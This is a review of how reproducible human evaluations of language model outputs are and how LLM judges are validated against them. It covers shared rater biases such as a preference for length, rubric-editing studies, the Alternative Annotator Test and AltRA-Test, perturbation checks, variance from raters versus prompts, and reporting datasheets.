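Belz, Thomson and others organised the ReproHum project to test how reproducible human evaluations are. ReproHum selects studies with enough available material, so its papers are probably better documented than most. Even so, Calò and colleagues found many faults in four rating forms from papers in the project. They asked three experts in interface design to score each form on seven principles, from 0 (not met) to 2 (met). The best form averaged 1.19 and the worst 0.29. Some forms, for example, didn't mark which questions were compulsory, didn't check what raters typed, or started with questionable default answers.

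The scores are rough because the experts agreed only weakly with each other (0.34 on a chance-corrected scale) and marked some forms down for lacking a submit button that was missing only because of how the researchers had set up the test. The study also didn't measure whether the faults changed any labels.

A default answer on the rating form could easily raise agreement between raters, even if they score at random. Two raters who score texts from 1 to 5 at random match 20% of the time. If each also leaves the form on its default of 3 in 40% of cases, they match 33% of the time. Kappa is still 0, because it corrects for a habit that is the same on every item. But it doesn't correct for a shared preference for longer answers when raters compare pairs of answers, because the longer answer is A in some pairs and B in others, and two raters who favor length will switch between A and B together.

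### How LLM judges inherit the problem

Researchers usually accept an LLM judge because it matches human labels. If those labels mostly record length, the test rewards the wrong judge. With majority labels from the length example, the results would be:

| Judge | Match with the majority label |
|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 90% |
| A fourth rater of the same kind | 74% |
| Always picks the better answer | 50% |

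A program that only counts words would therefore look better than a person, and a perfect judge of quality would look useless. The 69% match in Chen and colleagues' web-page study could partly reflect a preference for length that the judge and the raters shared.

Comparing several LLM judges with each other doesn't solve the problem, because they can share a bias as easily as people can. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether clearer rubrics would help. They used five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and three existing sets of human labels: SummEval (news summaries), HealthBench and USR (conversations). They split each rubric into separate criteria and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the ones on which the judges disagreed most. They gave the model examples that had divided the judges, along with the judges' reasons, but no human labels.

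| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.005 |

The first column uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does and works with any number of raters. The second column uses a different measure for each dataset, so its rows can't be compared. Only the gain on SummEval was large enough to count as an effect under the rules Han and Kim set in advance. The judges on that dataset agreed more with each other but no more with the experts who originally scored the summaries.

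As a control, Han and Kim had the same model rewrite an equal number of other criteria. On SummEval, this barely changed agreement among the judges, so choosing the disputed criteria mattered. Agreement with people was slightly higher with the control rubric than with the main one on all three datasets, though these differences could be due to chance.

Han and Kim's explanation is that the rewriting model had no information about how the human raters had understood an unclear criterion. For example, a criterion that a summary should be "relevant" could mean that it must cover every important point or that it must leave out minor ones. If the experts had the first meaning in mind and the new rubric spells out the second, the judges will agree more with each other but no more with the experts.

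Judges can also agree on a plain mistake. One HealthBench criterion requires that an answer not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim gave the judges an invented answer that was only a follow-up question. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer failed the criterion but then recorded a pass. GPT-6 Luna also recorded a pass. A researcher who looked only at these two verdicts would see perfect agreement.

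The main result rests on only one dataset, and three of the five judges were Claude models, as was the model that rewrote the rubrics. The confidence intervals account for variation between articles and conversations, but not for the small number of judges. For SummEval, the intervals are also consistent with a small improvement in agreement with people, of up to 0.021. This agreement was measured against old labels, so the study can't show whether the judges became better or worse at recognising a good summary.

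### Whose rubric changed?

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had more success bringing LLM judges closer to human scores. They had GPT-4o and a Llama model score school essays and judge how well answers followed instructions. The edited rubrics for separate criteria included three scored examples and extra context where available, and the models judged each criterion in its own request.

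With GPT-4o, the edits generally helped on essays. For word choice on one essay task, Kendall's tau with the human scores rose from 0.439, when the model judged all the criteria in one request, to 0.554 with the full set of edits. On instruction-following, tau rose from 0.167 to 0.471, but separate requests alone raised it to 0.464, so the examples and context added almost nothing. With Llama, adding the examples and context sometimes lowered agreement with the human scores. For word choice on the same essay task, tau fell from 0.547 with separate requests to 0.507 with the full set of edits.

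The edited rubrics included essay examples with human scores, which gave the models information about how the raters had marked. Han and Kim's rewriting model had no such information. This may be why Huynh and colleagues found gains in agreement with people and Han and Kim did not, although the two projects also used different models, tasks and edits.

Only the LLM judges received the edited rubrics. The human scores came from existing datasets, whose raters had used the original rubrics. The study is good evidence that editing a judge's instructions can help it reproduce existing scores, but it doesn't show what would happen if people used the clearer rubric too. They might give different scores, which the judge might match less well. If the original raters had rewarded long essays, for example, scored examples could teach the judge to do the same, and its agreement with their scores would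 rise.

Huynh and colleagues also found that the judges matched human scores on instruction-following more closely when all three people had given the same score. One would expect this if unanimous scores are more accurate, but equally if they are the cases where a shared bias is strongest, as in the pairs that survive filtering in the length example.

### What the Alternative Annotator Test assumes

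A percentage match doesn't say how good a judge has to be before it can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a statistical rule for deciding. It needs at least three raters and typically 50 to 100 items, and it works like this:

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, compare how closely that rater and the LLM match the remaining raters.
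2. Calculate how often the LLM matches them at least as well as the rater does, and how often the rater matches them at least as well as the LLM does. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the LLM's figure is significantly higher than the rater's figure minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using an LLM.
4. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

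Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one of six LLMs passed with at least one prompting method. The exception seems to be MT-bench, which involved comparing conversations with two chatbots. Of the ten tasks, this is the closest to ordinary preference labeling. But its three experts had each judged only about 82 items on average, so the test may have had too little data to detect a good LLM judge.

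This improves on asking whether 69% is high enough, because it compares the LLM with what a person would achieve on the same items. But it assumes, as Calderon and colleagues state openly, that the raters' combined judgment can stand in for the correct labels when nobody knows them. They also prove that, when the task is to choose a category, the best possible judge under their test is one that always returns the majority vote, even when the majority is wrong.

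The length example shows what can follow. With three raters, the expected results are:

| LLM judge | LLM matches the others at least as well | Rater matches the others at least as well | Result with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 99% | 87% | Pass |
| Always picks the better answer | 74% | 92% | Fail |

The first judge ties with a rater whenever that rater also picks the longer answer. When the rater picks the shorter one, the other two raters have usually both picked the longer one, so the judge wins. With 100 items, this judge would very probably pass even with no allowance.

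In SummEval, a less extreme case, experts had given 89% of summaries the top score of 5 for consistency with the source article. Mistral-v3, a small model whose scores were similarly lopsided, passed on consistency with 87% in the first column of results, while the other models scored around 45%. A judge that gave every summary a 5 without reading it would score at least 89%, because it would tie whenever the rater also gave a 5. The rater could then lead by at most 11 points, well within the 20-point allowance for experts. Calderon and colleagues recognise that lopsided scores are a problem and propose giving rare scores more weight.

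They also warn that someone could make an LLM look good by comparing it with poor raters, and ask researchers to describe their raters and report agreement. This helps guard against careless or unqualified raters, who tend to disagree, but is much less effective against a shared bias, which raises agreement.

### A newer test with the same limit

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, extend the method to datasets in which different people judged different items, as is common with preference labels. They repeatedly draw three human labels for each item, replace one at random with the LLM's label, and compare agreement before and after. The LLM passes if the evidence shows that agreement R doesn't fall by more than a tenth of the original disagreement:

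R with the LLM > R without it − 0.1 × (1 − R without it)

In the length example, agreement among three raters is 0.36, so it could fall to about 0.30. If the LLM always picks the longer answer, agreement instead rises to about 0.52. Omar and colleagues suggest that an LLM that raises agreement may be a better choice than another person from the same pool. That is reasonable if the raters share a sound idea of quality. On MultiPref, including Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33. Gemini may have applied the raters' standard of quality more consistently than they did, or it may have more consistently favoured the same superficial features.

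The best evidence for the test comes from a set of photographs whose correct labels are known. The average rater was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test therefore works well in the favourable case where people are nearly always right. But most of the preference datasets in the study, which covered text, images, video and speech, had human agreement below 0.2. An LLM that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

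The paper states that the test can't detect errors that the LLM shares with the raters. In a simulation where people and the LLM tended to make the same mistakes, only 2% of the LLMs that were less accurate than the raters passed. But at the paper's usual settings, simulated raters gave the correct label at least half the time, so the shared mistake was never the most popular answer. Those settings therefore don't cover cases like the length example, where 80% of raters choose the longer answer when it is worse.

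Even when a pass reflects the raters' shared view, the model may fit some of them poorly. Omar and colleagues tested LLMs on the chatbot safety conversations that Aroyo and colleagues collected, and four passed when the labels were drawn from all the raters together. When Omar and colleagues required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, succeeded. The other three failed among Latine raters.

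## How can a protocol be tested, and what should be reported?

Agreement between raters can't reveal a fault they all share. To find one, researchers have to deliberately change something and check the labels. The labels suggest a fault if they change when something irrelevant does, such as whether an answer is on the left or right of the screen, or if they stay the same after a change that should matter, such as replacing a safe dose with a dangerous one.

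### What can each test reveal?

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same pair later | Guessing, and preferences too weak to last | Any bias that is the same both times |
| Swap the two answers | A pull towards one side of the screen | Length, tone and anything else that moves with the answer |
| Reword the question | Labels that depend on phrasing | A misreading that survives the new wording |
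| Include pairs of known quality | Carelessness or missing knowledge | A bias that happens to favour the right answer |
| Change only a surface feature | The pull of that feature | Features that nobody thought to vary |
| Use a second protocol on some pairs | Effects of the first protocol's form, raters or time limit | Faults that both protocols share |
| Interview the raters | Different readings of the criteria | Influences that raters don't notice |

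A rater who always prefers the longer answer could pass the first three tests, because they will choose it again a week later, on the other side of the screen, and when the question changes.

Researchers should pick the pairs to repeat at random, because repeating only obvious ones would make raters look more consistent than they are. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating within a short time, while other studies found that extreme ratings were steadier than middling ones.

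A repeat also keeps the question and the form the same, so it can't show how much those matter. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, measured a similar effect in LLM judges that scored how appropriately language learners had expressed themselves. When the same model repeated its scoring with the same instructions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91 to 0.94. When Kishore counted the choice of model and instructions as sources of error, reliability was only 0.74, though this was measured on a different scale that also ends at 1. Spreading the scoring over several models and sets of instructions improved reliability most, while running the same set-up more often improved it least.

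A test that swaps the order of the two responses also needs to repeat pairs in the same order, because raters sometimes change their choices even when the order stays the same. If raters change 20% of their choices when they see a pair again in the same order, and 30% when they see it in reverse, only the extra 10 percentage points are evidence that position matters.

Researchers can test a protocol by rewording the question or the material that raters judge. In a small survey, Ghafouri and colleagues slightly reworded prompts, and about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores to versions with the same meaning. They don't present this as a controlled experiment. Any test of this kind also requires someone to decide whether two wordings are equivalent.

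Raters can also be perfectly consistent while interpreting the same criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect this. They suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether particular items work differently for different groups.

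Interviews are most useful before the main study, when researchers can still change the instructions. Elangovan and colleagues describe a procedure in which one group of workers looks for ambiguous cases, some of these become labelled examples in the instructions, and workers then do the task with the improved version. Raters can probably say what they took "helpful" to mean, but their explanations of why they chose a particular answer are less reliable, since raters in Wu's experiment often justified choices they hadn't made.

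Researchers can test whether raters notice a known difference, such as a planted error, by including pairs in which one answer is clearly better. With 20 such pairs, a rater choosing at random has a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. But a rater who picks the longer answer 80% of the time, regardless of quality, will get about 80% right if the better answer is always longer, and about 50% right if it is longer in half the pairs. The planted errors should be as subtle as real ones, because an obvious one, such as an answer to the wrong prompt, tests only whether the rater is paying attention.

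The most direct way to test whether length affects preferences is to pair an answer with a padded copy of itself. This isolates length better than using rewritten answers, as in the study with lawyers.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) used a version that needs no new ratings. Eight models had summarized the emotion in each of 290 Bangla sentences with one to five emojis, and three people had scored every summary from 1 to 5. Models that used more emojis tended to score higher. The researchers then looked only at the 2,599 cases in which two models had used the same number of emojis for the same sentence. In these cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth place to first, and Grok 4 Fast from last to fourth.

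The two rankings were nearly unrelated (a correlation of 0.12), although the abstract says that this comparison reverses the leaderboard. Matching also produces an unusual sample. If one model nearly always uses five emojis and another usually uses two or three, their responses match only when at least one model departs from its usual number.

### Correcting cheap labels with a second protocol

A second protocol is most informative when it measures something closer to what the researchers want to know. Elangovan and colleagues cite an old experiment on computer menus in which people preferred a two-level menu but worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. Asking more people which menu they preferred would not have revealed the difference in speed and errors.

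*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* suggests using about 50–100 labels vetted by experts to correct a larger, cheaper set. Suppose crowd workers prefer A on 62% of 1,000 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they prefer A 60% of the time and experts prefer it 52% of the time. Subtracting the 8-point difference gives a corrected win rate of 54%. The precision of this figure depends on how often the two groups disagree:

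| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction, if crowd and experts differ on 10 of the 100 pairs | about 7 points |
| Correction, if they differ on 30 of the 100 pairs | about 11 points |
| The experts' 100 labels alone | about 10 points |

If the crowd and the experts differ on 30 pairs, the researchers would do slightly better by ignoring the crowd's 1,000 labels. The correction helps only when the crowd's labels match the experts' fairly well.

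### More prompts or more raters?

Those margins of error treat every judgment as independent, which is wrong when a few people each judge many pairs. Suppose each of n prompts gets one judgment, and R raters share the work equally. The variance of A's win rate is then roughly

variance = v_r / R + (v_p + v_e) / n

- v_r measures how much raters differ in how often they prefer A overall.
- v_p measures how much prompts differ in the share of people who prefer A's answer.
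- v_e covers everything else in a single judgment, including chance and one rater's particular reaction to one prompt.

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Let v_r be 0.01, v_p be 0.04 and v_e be 0.20. The first value means that a rater's personal win rate for A is typically about 10 points from the average, since 0.1² is 0.01. The three add up to 0.25, which is the variance of a single fifty-fifty choice. The standard errors are:

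| | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 raters | 0.066 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 20 raters | 0.054 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| 100 raters | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

With five raters, the first term is 0.01 / 5 = 0.002, so adding prompts cannot reduce the standard error below √0.002, or about 0.045.

A calculation that ignores raters would give a standard error of 0.016 for 1,000 prompts, a third of the true value with five raters. A win rate of 55% would then appear more than three standard errors above 50%, when it is only about one above.

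To estimate v_r, researchers need to know who made each judgment. Suppose every rater judges 50 prompts, and the raters' personal win rates have a standard deviation of 0.12, and so a variance of 0.0144. Chance and the mix of prompts would produce a variance of 0.24 / 50 = 0.0048 even if all raters had the same tastes. Subtracting this leaves about 0.01 for v_r.

Collecting k judgments on each prompt changes the second part of the formula to v_p/n + v_e/(nk). For a fixed total number of judgments, this makes the win rate less precise. With 100 raters and 1,000 judgments, five judgments on each of 200 prompts give a standard error of 0.022, compared with 0.018 for one judgment on each of 1,000 prompts.

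Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, give the same advice, based on real data. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. The researchers drew many smaller simulated studies from these ratings and checked how often a second study would confirm the significant differences found in the first. For a fixed budget, they recommend one rating per item and as many items as possible. They also recommend dividing the work equally among raters and having the same rater judge every system's translation of a given text. They warn that other tasks may need a different balance.

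Some newer studies recommend many more ratings per item, but for a different purpose, which is to compare two models by how closely each matches human responses to the same items. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even the few existing test sets with many ratings per item don't have enough. In simulations for the 2024 version of the paper, one measure of error required at least 25 raters even with 1,000 items. Another, which counted how many items each model won, worked better with more items and fewer ratings on each.

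*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one measure on every dataset tested, though almost always with more than ten ratings per item. Extra ratings helped most with measures that depend on how opinion divides. A developer who wants only an overall win rate should therefore spread single judgments over many prompts and raters, but learning how people divide on each prompt requires many judgments per prompt.

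Both of these projects treated ratings on different items as independent. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of dropping that assumption, using social media comments that people had labelled in batches of 20. When the simulation accounted for who had labelled which batch, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The exact figures may not apply to real models, because the simulated "models" were sets of resampled human ratings, one with random errors added. But a study that ignores who made each judgment can clearly seem to have much more statistical power than it does.

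The emoji benchmark is an extreme case. The usual analysis found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population, none of the differences was significant. Removing one rater changed the winner in two of the three possible removals, and Claude 3 Haiku could finish first or last depending on which rater was removed.

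Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that three raters could never produce a reliable ranking, however many sentences they scored, and that 290 sentences would require 27 raters. Even 27 may be too few, because the models' average scores differed by less than one would expect from the raters' disagreements alone. The data therefore provide no real evidence of a difference that a larger panel could detect.

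### What should a report include?

The Human Evaluation Datasheet is a form for recording how a study worked. Shimorina and Belz's *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) covers how researchers chose the outputs, how they recruited and trained the raters, what raters saw on the screen, and the exact question they answered. The version in Shimorina and Belz's *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (2022) had 29 questions about the study and another 17 for each quality that raters judged, so researchers studying three qualities would have to answer 80 questions. The current version, in Belz and Thomson's *HEDS 3.0* (2025), has separate questions about agreement between raters and consistency within one rater.

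Elangovan and colleagues' checklist covers in more depth whether the study could support its conclusions. It includes items on whether each task contained only one question, whether raters could report unclear instructions, whether the models might have seen the test items in training, and whether anyone tested the output in real use.

*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which calls human evaluation "measurement infrastructure", gives a much shorter list of the minimum to report: recruitment, training, instructions, scale, session length, rules for settling disagreements, reliability, and uncertainty.

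Readers also need to know how the researchers divided the work among raters. The 2021 datasheet has a question about the total number of raters but no separate one about how many items each rater judged. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how papers report their raters, checks for both numbers and for the number of raters per item. Without these numbers, a reader can't tell whether 1,000 judgments came from five people or 100.

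The emoji benchmark reports its statistics unusually well, but the section on its study design leaves out much of what the raters experienced:

| What readers need | What the paper gives | What the study-design section leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 290 sentences, a stratified 5% sample | – |
| Answers | Eight named models with the same instructions and settings | – |
| Raters | Three fluent Bangla speakers | Recruitment, pay, training |
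| Question | A 1–5 scale for how well the emojis captured the emotion | Exact wording, meaning of each score |
| Screen and conditions | – | Layout, display order, session length |
| Division of work | Every rater scored every result | – |
| Merging | Averages, with some results for each rater | – |
| Reliability | Several measures of agreement between raters | Any repeated items |
| Uncertainty | An analysis that counts raters as a source of error | – |

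The missing details could help explain the scores. One rater's scores rose by 0.33 points for each extra emoji, another's rose by 0.09, and the third's hardly changed. If the instructions said the emojis should cover every emotion in the sentence, the first rater may have followed them more closely. If all eight results appeared together, raters could also have easily seen the differences in length. Each rater scored 2,320 results, so readers would want to know whether this took a few long days or several weeks.

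Reported agreement also depends on the statistic used. Sadab and Sakhawat first reported correlations of about 0.17 between raters as low but positive agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which also falls when raters use the scale differently, was only 0.014. Part of that drop doesn't affect how the models rank, because each rater scored all eight and a generous rater raises every model's score. More seriously, the raters' rankings of the models were almost unrelated or partly reversed, with correlations between −0.36 and 0.07.

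### Which checks are worth paying for?

Researchers who can't afford all of these steps can still take several of the most useful ones, which cost almost nothing. A computer can randomise the order of answers and store every vote with a rater identifier. Publishing the exact question and a screenshot takes a few minutes.

A study can use more raters without collecting more judgments, but it has to recruit and train them. In the earlier example, dividing 1,000 judgments among 20 raters instead of five cuts the standard error from 0.047 to 0.027. Going from 20 to 100 raters cuts it by only another 0.009, which may not justify training 80 more people if each needs a day.

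Small tests are the next easiest option. Adding 50 repeated pairs, 50 padded copies and 20 pairs of known quality to a study of 1,000 comparisons makes it 12% larger. At two minutes per comparison, that is four hours of raters' time. Tests of this size find only large faults. If raters choose the padded copy in 40 of 50 pairs, length is clearly affecting them. If their long-run rate were 55%, it would take about 400 pairs for the expected result to be two standard errors above 50%. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend small sets of repeated items, but say that nobody yet knows how much checking it takes to improve the data meaningfully.

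*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) argues that the effort a study requires should be measured by raters' working time rather than the number of labels. In its experiments, ranking summaries was more efficient than rating them for coherence but less efficient for repetition. The same test can also take much more rater time on one task than on another. In GDPval, where each comparison took over an hour, the 120 extra comparisons would take at least three weeks of full-time work. For a task like that, a researcher might repeat only a few items and put more effort into interviews.

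Documentation takes time as well. People who used the first version of the datasheet found it mostly straightforward but very time-consuming, and Shimorina and Belz acknowledge that it mainly helps later researchers. Belz and Thomson say the effort falls substantially with each use. They recommend completing the form before the study begins, when researchers can still easily fix a vague question or a panel that is too small. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) offers a selection of 20 questions for researchers who find the full form too long.

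The expensive checks are a second protocol with experts, long fact-checking sessions, and tests of whether people do better with an answer. According to *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, how much of this effort is justified depends on the consequences of a mistake. A wrong ranking of marketing slogans does little harm, so the cheap checks are probably enough. But if raters reward a reassuring answer that recommends a dangerous dose, someone could be injured, so paying doctors to examine a sample is easy to justify.

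The review recommends sending experts mainly the high-risk, borderline and disputed cases. This uses their limited time well, but they should also see a random sample of cases on which the ordinary raters agreed. If all the raters missed the same dangerous dose, the case would not appear among the disputed ones.
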